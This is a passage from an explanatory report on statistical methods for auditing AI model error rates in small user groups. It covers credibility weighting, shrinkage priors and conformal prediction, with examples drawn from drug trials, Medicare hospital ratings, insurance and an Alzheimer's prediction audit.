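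For warnings, the auditor mainly wants to find the groups with high error rates. Ji and colleagues do this with Thompson sampling. For each group, the program draws one plausible accuracy from the group's beta distribution. It then gets a label for a case from the group with the lowest draw, updates that group's distribution and repeats. Groups with bad records are chosen often, and groups with short records are chosen occasionally because their draws vary widely. Gelman and Price had shown that such draws avoid the small-group problem, since the average chance that a draw exceeds a limit is the same for every sample size. The draws work well for choosing which group to test next, though warnings based on them would be arbitrary.

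Ji and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, using the model's predicted classes as the groups. They needed 9% of the available labels to find the least accurate of 1,000 image classes, compared with 97% when checking cases at random. With only 10 or 14 classes, the method did little better than random checking or slightly worse. The classifiers are old, and the groups were kinds of object rather than people, but an audit with hundreds of small user groups would resemble the 1,000-class test, where the method did best.

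An auditor also has to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that tests a model on a task until the 97% credible interval for its score is less than 5 percentage points wide. Under the tool's statistical model, the true score has a 97% probability of lying in this interval. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned tests each, the tool stopped after 3–43% of the tests, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average. It skipped fewer tests when answers were marked right or wrong than when they were marked on a continuous scale, because a right-or-wrong mark carries less information.

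For the group with 3 errors in 15 answers, the interval is about 17 points wide, so the audit would continue. If the error rate stayed near 11%, narrowing the interval to 5 points would take roughly 700 answers. Few small groups have that many, and a warning doesn't require them. Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop when an estimate is precise from rules that stop when the evidence is enough to answer a particular question. For a warning, the only question is whether the error rate is above 15%. If the group's next 14 answers were all correct, the chance that its error rate is above 15% would fall below 5%, although the interval would still be about 14 points wide. If a group's true rate is close to 15%, even thousands of checks could leave the question open, but a wrong decision would do little harm, so the auditor can set a maximum number of checks.

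An audit that stops early can miss rare results. Pilditch's tool is more cautious about stopping when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so that it does not stop before a rare success appears. An auditor looking for rare errors would have to count the errors as successes to get the same protection. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues offer intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor stops, even if the predictions used to choose the cases are wrong. That guarantee requires more checks, and when it requires too many, they use a Bayesian model instead. A group with 15 answers would nearly always need the Bayesian model.

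### The same warning for everyone in the group

All four rules produce one decision per group, so a member with a routine question gets the same warning as a member with a question the model can't handle. More auditing makes the estimate of the group's error rate more precise but does not change this.

If each of the 1,000 groups in the example sends the same number of questions, and a warning is added after three errors in 15, about 12% of the answers that carry a warning are wrong, compared with 8% of all answers. About four-fifths of all wrong answers come from groups without a warning, because many groups are well served and even they receive some wrong answers.

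Smaller groups help only a little. An auditor could divide the 15 answers by subject and warn about medical questions but not travel questions. But with five answers for each of three subjects, $Z$ falls from 0.25 to 0.1, and each estimate moves closer to the complement. To tell which answers within a group are wrong, the auditor needs information about each answer, such as the model's confidence in it.

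## When pooling hides the groups that differ most

A blended estimate assumes that a group with few audited answers resembles the other groups. For atypical cases, that assumption is exactly what is in doubt. Suppose the model errs on 25% of its answers to one group, well above the 15% tolerance, and auditors have checked 15 of those answers. In the running example the population rate is 8% and 15 answers get a weight of 0.25, so the group's estimate will on average be

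$$0.25 \times 25\% + 0.75 \times 8\% = 12.25\%.$$

The 12.25% estimate is below the 15% tolerance. It is the average over many audits of the same size, so the shortfall isn't due to an unlucky sample. $Z$ has to exceed 7/17, or about 0.41, for the expected estimate to pass 15%, and that requires at least 32 answers. Even then, the estimate would fall below the tolerance by chance in roughly half of such audits.

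For this group, the raw error rate is a better guide than the blend. Its typical error is 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for the blend, and nearly all of the blend's error is bias. With 15 answers, blending improves the estimate for groups whose true rates lie between about 3% and 22% and worsens it for the rest. This matters little for groups below 3%, because their estimates stay far under the tolerance, but the groups above 22% are those that most need a warning. If true rates follow the beta distribution assumed so far, only about four groups in 1,000 are above 22%, so their worse estimates barely affect the average accuracy.

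The blended-rate rule gives a warning at six errors in 15 answers, and a group with a true error rate of 25% reaches that number only 15% of the time. The probability rule gives a warning at three errors, so it would catch this group 76% of the time, but it would also give many more false warnings.

### Intervals that hold on average but not for each group

Auditors may or may not be able to see the problem from an interval around the estimate, depending on what its coverage refers to. Coverage is how often an interval contains the truth. A figure of 95% can be an average over all groups or a guarantee for each one, and for Bayesian intervals it is normally only the average.

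Bersson and Hoff (2022), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, calculated how pooling affects intervals that predict a group's next outcome. In their example, each group has three observations and its own record gets a weight ($Z$) of 0.6. The intervals should contain the next outcome 75% of the time. By their formula, coverage is 77% for a group whose mean equals the population's, 63% for a group three between-group standard deviations away, and 34% for one six away. It keeps falling towards zero as the distance grows. This happens because the interval's centre is off by $1-Z$ times the group's distance from the population mean, while its width depends on the amount of data and doesn't grow with that distance.

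Intervals for an error rate can fail much sooner than the intervals in Bersson and Hoff's example, which are wider because they include the scatter of single outcomes. In the running example, a 95% Bayesian interval based on 15 answers contains a true rate of 25% only if the auditors find at least six errors. For a group with that true rate, this happens 15% of the time, so coverage is 15%, even though it averages 95% over groups.

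An interval computed from the group's own answers alone can guarantee 95% coverage for every group, but it is very wide. After three errors in 15 answers, the standard exact interval runs from 4% to 48%, while the Bayesian interval runs from 4% to 20%. Some intervals that ignore the other groups also fail to keep their guarantee. In one case Bersson and Hoff consider, outcomes take only two values, one unit above or below the group's mean. The classical interval, which assumes a normal distribution, contains the next outcome half the time instead of 75%. Right-or-wrong marks also take only two values, so auditors should avoid that formula for small groups. Bersson and Hoff's remedy combines the Bayesian model with conformal prediction.

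### Finding the exceptional group

Sometimes an auditor cares more about which group is worst than about its exact error rate. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a drug works for most patients but may fail in one subgroup. In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) simulated trials of 1,000 patients, modelled on a real lymphoma trial. Ten traits divided the patients into 25 overlapping subgroups, each with 15–80% of them. In one scenario, the drug had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients, and worked in all the others. The table shows how often, over 1,000 simulated trials, the subgroup with the least favourable estimate was the one where the drug had no effect.

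| Method | Correct subgroup found |
|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 51% |
| Lasso | 52% |
| Ridge | 20% |
| Horseshoe | 65% |
| Model averaging | 66% |

Lasso and ridge both penalise differences between subgroups, lasso in proportion to their size and ridge in proportion to their square. The horseshoe is a prior distribution with a tall peak at zero difference and long tails. Model averaging fits one model per subgroup, letting only that subgroup differ from the rest, and combines the results.

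Pulling subgroup estimates together, known as shrinkage, can make an exceptional subgroup easier to find. This is probably because, without shrinkage, small subgroups that look bad by chance are hard to distinguish from the exceptional one. Shrinkage moves their estimates further than it moves the estimate for a subgroup of 300 patients.

That advantage would probably disappear if the exceptional group were also one of the smallest, as underrepresented groups usually are. In the running example, the expected estimate is 12.25% for a group with a true error rate of 25% and 15 audited answers, and 12.5% for a group with a true rate of 13% and 405 audited answers. An auditor ranking groups by blended rates would therefore usually put the two about level or in the wrong order.

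Shrinkage also barely improved the estimates for exceptional groups. Across six scenarios, Wolbers and colleagues counted 29 subgroups whose true effect differed from the overall effect by roughly 10% or more. For these, the typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.24 without shrinkage and 0.23 with the horseshoe. For the other 121, it fell from 0.22 to 0.14, so nearly all of the gain came from subgroups that resembled the rest. Model averaging was best at finding the exceptional subgroup, but in the worst case among the 29, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 35% of the time.

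A follow-up by Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, repeated the scenario with more versions of Bayesian shrinkage. In the main comparison, these found the right subgroup 63–67% of the time, again compared with 51% without shrinkage. For that subgroup, though, the unshrunk estimate was the most accurate, and its intervals had the intended 95% coverage, compared with 73–93% with shrinkage.

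The unshrunk estimates did badly in a different way. For whichever subgroup appeared worst, the one a reader of a real trial would look at, they overstated the hazard ratio by about a third on average. (The hazard ratio compares how fast patients relapse or die under the two treatments, and 1 means no difference.) The most extreme of 25 estimates tends to be one that chance has exaggerated, and shrinkage corrects most of that exaggeration.

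In a second set of simulations, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups, the success rate was 70% without shrinkage, 77–79% with a separate model for each trait, and 89–90% with one model for all the traits together. Much of the last gain came from adjusting for patients' other traits, which explained part of the variation in outcomes, rather than from shrinkage. The separate models reached 87–89% once they made the same adjustment. Someone auditing a language model could similarly adjust for question difficulty before comparing groups.

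The lymphoma trial shows how much these choices can matter. In its low-risk subgroup, which had only 40 relapses or deaths, the raw hazard ratio was 1.17, so the new treatment appeared to do harm. The shrunken estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model and the prior, and all of them pointed to a benefit. The raw interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19, so the subgroup's own data were consistent with either benefit or harm, and the shrunken estimates pointed to a benefit mainly because the models assumed that the subgroup resembled the others.

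### Why the shape of the prior matters

$Z$ depends only on the amount of data, so when $Z$ is 0.25, the gap between a group's observed rate and the population's shrinks by three-quarters, whether the group is 12 points above the population or 45. This is the correct Bayesian answer if the groups' true rates follow a suitable distribution with thin tails, such as the beta distribution in the example, in which a group with a 50% error rate practically never occurs.

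An auditor who thinks such groups may exist can use a prior with longer tails. Suppose 98% of groups follow the original beta distribution, while the other 2% are equally likely to have any error rate from 0 to 100%. The table shows the estimates after 15 audited answers.

| Errors | Raw rate | Original prior | Prior with longer tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 11% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
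| 6 | 40% | 16% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 53% | 19.3% | 49% |

Three errors are easy to explain as bad luck in an ordinary group, so the second prior gives nearly the same estimate as the first. Eight errors are harder to explain that way, so the second prior keeps the estimate close to the raw rate. The horseshoe prior similarly shrinks small differences almost to zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged.

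The longer-tailed prior has limited benefit for the group with a true rate of 25%. The blended rate now exceeds the tolerance at five errors instead of six, which raises the chance of a warning from 15% to 31%. But the group will most likely have three or four errors, which still trigger no warning. The prior mainly protects groups for which the model fails badly, and it relies on the auditor's guess of 2%, which a small audit can hardly check.

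Something in the ridge fit other than the shape of its prior must have caused its poor result in the 2024 simulations, perhaps the way it set the strength of the penalty. Ridge is equivalent to a normal prior, which has thin tails, but the normal priors in the follow-up found the exceptional subgroup 62–67% of the time, about as often as the horseshoe. The horseshoe did have slightly better coverage than a normal prior in the same model, so the shape matters, but much less than the gap between 20% and 65% suggests.

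All these priors also assume exchangeability, which means that before anyone sees the data, a subgroup's label gives no clue about whether its effect will be large or small, as Wolbers and colleagues explain. This was reasonable in the lymphoma trial, since nobody had a medical reason to expect a different result in low-risk patients. Where such a reason exists, Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving that subgroup's difference unshrunk. With AI models there often is a reason, because a group that is rare in the audit is often rare in the training data too, and models tend to do worse on cases they were rarely trained on.

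### When having little data predicts a bad result

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, ran into this problem on its Hospital Compare website, which published each hospital's death rate within 30 days of a heart attack. The national average is about 15%. Some hospitals treat only a few such patients a year, so Medicare used a model that adjusted for the patients' ages and illnesses and then shrank each hospital's remaining effect towards a single national mean. A hospital with hardly any patients therefore came out as about average.

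But hospitals that treat few heart attacks tend to have higher death rates, even allowing for how ill their patients are. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) compared the model's figures with the records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated deaths at low-volume hospitals, and adding each hospital's number of heart attack patients improved its predictions.

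George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, supported the same criticism by fitting several models to two years of Medicare data and predicting deaths in the following six months. In the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients, 28.3% of the 1,302 patients died. A version of Medicare's model predicted 23.1%, or about 68 too few deaths. A model that shrank each hospital's estimated rate towards the typical rate for its volume predicted 28.4%.

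Patients at the small hospitals were older and sicker, so George and colleagues also matched each of them with five similar patients at high-volume hospitals. Of these comparison patients, 19.8% died. The gap in death rates between the two kinds of hospital was therefore about 8.5 percentage points, while Medicare's model predicted 1.5.

Checking hospitals one at a time could not have revealed this, because three patients are too few to rule out any plausible prediction. The test works because the small hospitals have enough patients when combined, and an AI auditor can combine small groups in the same way. If 100 groups have 15 audited answers each and their average true error rate is 8%, the combined error rate should be close to 8%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. A combined rate of 16% would show beyond reasonable doubt that the population mean is the wrong target for these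 groups, even though no single group's record could show it.

Statisticians disagreed about whether Medicare should shrink small hospitals' death rates towards a worse rate. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a committee that advised Medicare defended shrinkage itself. It pointed out that a hospital with two patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate is very unlikely to lie outside 5–25%. The committee made it a top priority to study shrinkage targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics, and recommended evaluating more flexible priors. However, it took no side on whether those characteristics should include the number of patients, for three reasons.

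One concern was fairness to good small hospitals, which have too few results of their own to move their estimates far from a poor target. Another was that low volume can result from poor quality as well as cause it, if patients and doctors avoid a bad hospital. The committee also worried that the model might not fully account for how ill patients at small hospitals are, in which case using a volume-based target would hold the hospitals responsible for their patients' condition.

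The last two concerns matter less for a warning about an AI model, because they bear on whether a hospital deserves its rating. A user who needs to know how often answers are wrong doesn't need to know whether the model or the difficulty of the questions is to blame. The first concern applies fully. In the quarter of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients, Medicare's model rated all 1,116 as average, while George and colleagues' fullest model rated 906 of them as having high mortality. They concede that a good small hospital's own results may not outweigh those of its peers, and suggest publishing the uncertainty around each rate and adding characteristics to the model that separate good small hospitals from bad ones.

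Scarcity also doesn't predict bad results everywhere. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, found that higher volume went with lower mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. In England, *Do small hospitals have lower quality* found no significant link between hospital size and mortality for hip fractures and strokes. For heart attacks, where average mortality was 5.3%, it was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with more than 550 beds than in those with fewer than 400. AI auditors would also have to check the link for each kind of task, since a model may do badly on local statistics for a small language community but do well on arithmetic.

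### Choosing a better complement

Actuaries can answer the charge that shrinkage hides unusual groups by faulting the complement rather than the weighting. In a 1996 paper, *The Complement of Credibility*, the actuary Joseph Boor proposed that a good complement should be accurate, unbiased, statistically independent of the group's own record, easy to obtain and compute, and logically related to what that record measures. Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, US actuaries should choose outside data with characteristics similar to the group's own, and should not use data they cannot adjust to be similar.

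A population mean is easy to obtain, but for groups that are rare in the training data it will often be biased. Suppose the pooled record of comparable small groups shows an error rate of 16%. If $Z$ stays at 0.25, the group with three errors in 15 answers now has an estimate of

$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 16\% = 17\%,$$

and the blended-rate rule gives a warning where it previously gave none.

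The new complement would also change $Z$. If the small groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around 16%, $k$ rises from 45 to about 148 and $Z$ falls to 0.09. The estimate is then 16.4%, still above the tolerance. But a group with one error in 15 answers, an observed rate of under 7%, would also get a warning, because its estimate would be 15.1%. So would a group with no audited answers. The decision now depends almost entirely on the complement, and a small group that the model serves well is in the same position as the good small hospital.

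Auditors can reduce this problem by setting the target with a hierarchy or a regression, which can use more information about each group. George and colleagues began with a regression in which a hospital's expected effect was a linear function of the logarithm of its volume. That one term gave almost three-quarters of their fullest model's improvement in fit, measured by log-likelihood on the later patients. The fullest model also used the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, both associated with lower mortality, and whether a hospital could perform certain heart procedures. With characteristics like these, two hospitals of the same size can have different targets.

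They also let the variation between hospitals depend on volume and found more variation among small hospitals, which is a reason to shrink small hospitals' estimates less than a single $k$ would. An audit of a model that performs erratically on rare groups may need the same correction.

A regression can detect that a characteristic matters only if enough groups share it. If a small group differs from the others for a reason the recorded characteristics don't reflect, its estimate will still move towards a target that doesn't suit it.

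### How the choice of groups decides the answer

Before computing a weight, someone has to decide which people form a group and which other groups resemble it. Suppose 3 of 15 audited answers for older speakers of a minority language are wrong. The error rate is 14% for all speakers of the language and 7% for all older users. With $Z$ at 0.25, the estimate is 15.5% if the complement is the rate for the language, which leads to a warning, and 10.25% if it is the rate for the age group, which does not.

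Hospital statisticians have argued over this issue, which they call peer grouping. In a presentation on the right target for smoothing hospital rates, Bohl (2013) called peer groups controversial because they change the rankings and what those rankings mean. Bohl advised choosing groups that have conceptual and empirical support and suit the outcome. For AI audits, this probably means grouping by what predicts errors, such as the kind of question or the language, before grouping by demographic labels.

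Letting an algorithm form the groups doesn't avoid the problem. Van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, sorted 84 economic sectors into five risk groups for a life insurer. The median sector had fewer than two expected deaths a year. When they clustered the raw records, small and medium-sized sectors filled the best and worst groups, because a single death can change a small sector's record from excellent to terrible. When they shrank each sector's record with credibility weights before clustering, large sectors filled the extremes and small ones moved towards the middle.

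This has clear advantages for an insurer. The factors used to adjust premiums changed by 7% on average from one year's rates to the next, compared with 14–17% for clustering without credibility weights, and firms in small sectors no longer paid higher premiums because of one unlucky death. But van Rijn and colleagues tested how stable the groups were and how clearly they differed, not whether small sectors' later deaths matched their new rates. A small sector with truly dangerous work would also start near the middle, and its premium would then be based on its group's pooled record. The researchers also chose the number of groups. Most of the conclusions also held with three or seven groups, but the advantage in stability was less consistent with seven.

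An auditor who can't justify one grouping over another can calculate the estimate under each. In the example, if the observed error rate stayed at 20%, both complements would lead to a warning only after more than 72 answers, nearly five times as many as the auditors have checked.

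## Conformal prediction for small and unseen groups

Credibility weighting supplements a short record with an estimate based on other people's records. Conformal prediction widens the model's answer into a set of labels or an interval instead of estimating the error rate. It works with any model and doesn't assume a particular distribution for the errors, such as the beta distribution in the running example.

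### From scores to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, has four steps. Suppose the developer of the model that predicts the rise in blood sugar after a meal wants 90% coverage.

1. The developer chooses a score that is high when a prediction fits the truth badly. Here it is the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual rise.
2. The developer computes this score on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training. Suppose it has 99 patients with one meal each.
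3. The developer sorts the scores and picks a threshold. For coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ calibration cases, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 patients that is the 90th score, say 50 mg/dL.
4. For a new patient, the method returns every value whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the model predicts a rise of 60, the interval runs from 10 to 110.

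When the answer is a label, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that label. With a threshold of 0.8, the prediction set contains every label with an assigned probability of at least 0.2. The calibration set has to record the correct answer to each question, not just whether an auditor marked the model's answer right or wrong, and the model has to be able to score that correct answer.

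The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking with the 99 calibration patients' scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and the interval contains the true value in exactly those cases. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the general result that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no two scores are equal, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

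Exchangeability fails if the calibration patients come from one hospital and the new patient from another, or if patients change over time. It also fails if some calibration patients contribute many meals each, because meals from the same person resemble each other.

### Large sets as warnings

Unlike a group's error rate, a large prediction set can serve as a warning about a single case. If the set contains two diagnoses that need different treatments, the doctor can see that the model's output is not enough to choose between them. A hospital could also set a limit on the width of an interval and have a person check every case above it.

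An interval's width can indicate which patients' predictions are less reliable only if the score lets the width vary. If the score is the absolute error, every patient gets an interval of the same width, plus or minus 50 mg/dL in this example. Developers can make the width vary by dividing each error by an estimate of how large errors usually are for that kind of case.

Small sets are also less reliable than the coverage figure suggests, because the 90% is an average over all sets. Suppose 20 of 100 cases get large sets that always contain the true label, and the other 80 get a single label. If overall coverage is 90%, 10 of those 80 labels are wrong, an error rate of 12.5%.

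### How a small group loses coverage

The same averaging can hide low coverage in a small group. Suppose the blood-sugar model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL for 98% of patients and 60 mg/dL for the other 2%, whose condition delays digestion. A threshold of about 50 mg/dL covers 90% of patients overall but only about 60% of the small group, which would need a threshold of 99 mg/dL to reach 90%. More calibration data would not help, because the threshold is already right for the population as a whole.

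Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, give a limit on this shortfall. For a group with share $\pi$ of the population, coverage can't fall short of the target by more than

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

With a 90% coverage target, a group that makes up half of the population has coverage of at least 80%, but coverage for a group that makes up a tenth or less could in principle be zero.

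Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage for every possible input. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) restates the theorem behind this limit, which applies to inputs that vary continuously. Any method with 90% coverage for each exact input, whatever the data look like, must return infinitely wide intervals at least 90% of the time. The calibration set has no other patient with exactly the same measurements, so it can't show how large the model's errors are for this one. Researchers therefore aim for coverage within groups.

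### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest way to get coverage within groups is to calibrate each group on its own cases, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The ranking argument applies unchanged inside each group, so every group gets its own coverage guarantee, however unusual its errors are.

The drawback is that each threshold depends on few cases. With 15 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the position is $\lceil 16 \times 0.9 \rceil = 15$, so the threshold is the largest of the 15 scores, and one unusual case can set the width for the whole group. At 95% the position is $\lceil 16 \times 0.95 \rceil = 16$, but there are only 15 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) states that, in general, a group needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases for a finite threshold, which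 is 9 cases at 90% and 19 at 95%.

Rounding up also makes the prediction sets for small groups somewhat larger than necessary. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, the smallest group has 32 calibration cases and the largest 355. Average coverage can therefore exceed the 90% target by up to 3 percentage points in the smallest group, but by at most 0.3 in the largest.

Even the guarantee for a single group is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Once the developer has drawn one and set the threshold, the group's coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that this coverage follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With 15 cases and a 90% target, the probability of falling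 short can also be calculated directly. Coverage is below 90% only if all 15 scores lie in the lowest 90% of the group's true distribution, which has a probability of $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%.

| Calibration cases | Threshold at 90% | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that it is below 80% | Threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | infinite | 100% | 0 | 0 | infinite |
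| 9 | largest score | 90% | 39% | 13% | infinite |
| 15 | largest score | 93.8% | 21% | 3.5% | infinite |
| 100 | 91st score | 90.1% | 45% | 0.2% | 96th score |

With 100 calibration cases, coverage falls below 90% nearly half the time, but rarely by much. Duchi's analysis gives a typical deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and 1 point for 1,000. For small calibration sets, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose guaranteeing, with a stated probability, the coverage of the particular threshold in use. A developer who wants to be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage needs at least 22 cases, because $0.9^{22}$ is just under 10%.

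An infinite set signals that the group has too little data, much as a small $Z$ does. But the conformal minimum of 9 or 19 cases depends only on the chosen coverage, whereas the number of cases needed for a large enough $Z$ depends on how much groups differ. If all groups were alike, 15 cases would still give an infinite set at 95% coverage, even though the population's threshold would be valid for the group.

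Developers often avoid infinite sets by pooling data. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes a method that gives labels with similar scores a shared threshold. Any label too rare to group this way gets the threshold calculated from all calibration cases. The rarest labels are therefore still subject to the problem that separate calibration was meant to fix, which is that the population-wide threshold fits unusual groups poorly.

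### Groups that overlap

Mondrian prediction requires each person to belong to exactly one group. An 85-year-old woman who speaks a minority language belongs to at least three, and a separate group for each combination would soon leave hardly any cases in each. Gibbs and colleagues keep the broader groups and let the threshold depend on all those to which a person belongs:

$$\text{threshold}(x) = \sum_{G \ni x} \beta_G.$$

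Each group $G$ adds its own amount $\beta_G$ to the threshold of every case in it. Quantile regression fits these amounts by minimizing a total penalty, which is $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which a calibration score exceeds its threshold and $\alpha$ for each unit by which it falls short. Raising $\beta_G$ slightly increases the penalty at rate $\alpha$ for each case in the group below its threshold and reduces it at rate $1-\alpha$ for each case above. At the best fit these changes balance, so a share $1-\alpha$ of the group's scores lies below their thresholds. This holds for every group at once, even when groups overlap.

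The method extends this balance to a new person by including that person in the fit. For each possible answer, it computes the score, refits the thresholds with that score added, and keeps the answer if its score does not exceed the new threshold. Gibbs and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids refitting for every answer, though each new case still requires an optimisation. Leaving the new person out takes less computation, but in their simulations this caused coverage to fall well below the target when the number of groups was 5–10% of the number of calibration cases.

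The guarantee is at least $1-\alpha$ for every group. With continuous scores, there is also an upper limit of

$$1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(G)},$$

where $P(G)$ is the group's share of the population. With 1,000 calibration cases, ten groups, and a group that makes up 1.5% of people, the extra term is 0.67. The limit then allows coverage of 100%, so it can't rule out that the group's sets are far larger than necessary. A version that adds a random element to each set has exactly the target coverage on average.

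Gibbs and colleagues tried the method on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities, with 650 communities for calibration and 200 random splits of the data. The ordinary method reached the target of 90% coverage overall but missed it when they weighted communities by the share of residents in a particular racial group. The new method met the target under each weighting. It can also estimate how far coverage will miss the target for traits outside the guarantee, and it indicated coverage below the target in communities with older residents. An auditor could use such estimates to warn particular users.

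All of this requires knowing which groups a person belongs to. If a patient's record could have come from any of several hospitals, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows how to combine the hospitals' prediction sets so that coverage holds for each hospital without identifying the right one. The combined set has to maintain coverage even for the hospital with the hardest cases, so it will often be larger than the set for the patient's actual hospital.

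### Groups with no calibration cases

A separate threshold can't be calibrated for a group that has never appeared in the data. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) consider predicting the test score of a child in a new classroom, using data from a study that sampled classrooms and then children within them. Ordinary calibration on all the children is invalid because children in the same classroom resemble each other.

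Hierarchical conformal prediction assumes exchangeability at two levels. The order of the classrooms carries no information, and neither does the order of the children within each. Each of the $K$ calibration classrooms gets a weight of $1/(K+1)$, split equally among its children. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite score that stands for the new classroom. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. A classroom with 5 children therefore counts as much as one with 500, whereas in ordinary calibration the largest classrooms would mostly determine the threshold.

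Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$. The number of groups now matters as the number of cases did before. For 95% coverage, the method needs at least 19 calibration groups to give a finite threshold, however many cases each group contains. In a simulation with a target of 80%, ten calibration groups gave coverage of 85.5% and intervals 5.4 units wide. With 50 groups, which were also somewhat larger, coverage was 81.3% and the intervals were 3.8 units wide.

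This guarantee averages over the draw of the groups, including the new one. Coverage of 90% could mean 90% in every classroom, or 100% in nine out of ten classrooms and 0% in the tenth. Nobody can tell in advance which kind the new classroom is. For data with several outcomes per person, Lee and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits the average squared miss rate, so a few people with very high miss rates count for more. Its intervals are wider where the model fits badly.

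The assumption that groups are exchangeable is as doubtful here as it was for shrinkage, because a language missing from the calibration set is often rare in the training data too.

Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, point out that simply adding a new group's first few cases to the calibration set breaks the symmetry, because only the new group's sample is incomplete. Their method picks a larger group at random, gives the new group the same total size, and assigns an infinite score to each case the new group still lacks. It uses half of the new group's actual cases to adjust the predictions, through a weight that resembles $Z$, and the other half to help set the threshold.

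Mallick and colleagues tested this on the incomes of immigrants working full time in California. They used census areas as the groups, with 20 reference areas in each trial and a target of 90%.

| Cases from the new area | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (hierarchical method) | 98.3% | $531,000 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $316,000 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $248,000 |
| 20 | 93.8% | $175,000 |

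Using 20 local cases cut the interval width by 67%. Calibrating only on the area's own cases gave infinite intervals with 15 or fewer cases, and intervals $211,000 wide with 20. Even the best result, an interval $175,000 wide for one person's annual income, would be of little use for most decisions.

The method also requires a group's size to be independent of its outcomes. Death rates at small hospitals clearly violate this requirement. Moderate violations had little effect in sensitivity tests by Mallick and colleagues, but even then the guarantee no longer applies.

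### An audit of Alzheimer's predictions

The audit by Zhong, Wang and colleagues shows how population-wide and separate thresholds fail in practice. They used two models of Alzheimer's disease that predict brain measurements and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months after a single visit. The data covered 400 people in one study and 658 in another. An interval counted as correct only if it covered all of a visit's measurements. For nearly every attribute, they chose which group to treat as highest-risk before looking at the results.

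The table shows coverage for some of these groups in the first study, with one of the models and a target of 90%. The figures in brackets are widths relative to those from a single threshold based on the pooled data.

| Group | Test visits | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 87% (1.1) | 56% (0.8) | 91% (1.6) |
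| Severe dementia rating | 40 | 83% (1.0) | 78% (1.0) | 90% (2.1) |
| Low cognitive test score | 45 | 89% (1.1) | 71% (1.0) | 89% (1.6) |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85% (1.1) | 89% (1.2) | 93% (1.4) |
| Non-white | 81 | 95% (1.1) | 82% (0.8) | 95% (1.0) |
| Men | 277 | 91% (1.1) | 92% (1.0) | 91% (1.0) |

A coverage figure near 90% based on only 40 visits has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences in single rows are uncertain. The pattern across both studies is more certain. Under a single threshold, coverage for groups at high clinical risk averaged 6.1 points below the target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). Coverage for demographic groups was on target on average, although it fell short for older people and those with little education. An audit by race and sex alone would have missed most of the shortfall.

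In the paper's main result, high-risk groups had coverage more than one percentage point below target in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. The abstract attributes all 57 to population-wide thresholds. But the paper later reports failure rates of 44% for a single threshold and 71% for separate thresholds, so the 57 probably include every combination where either method failed.

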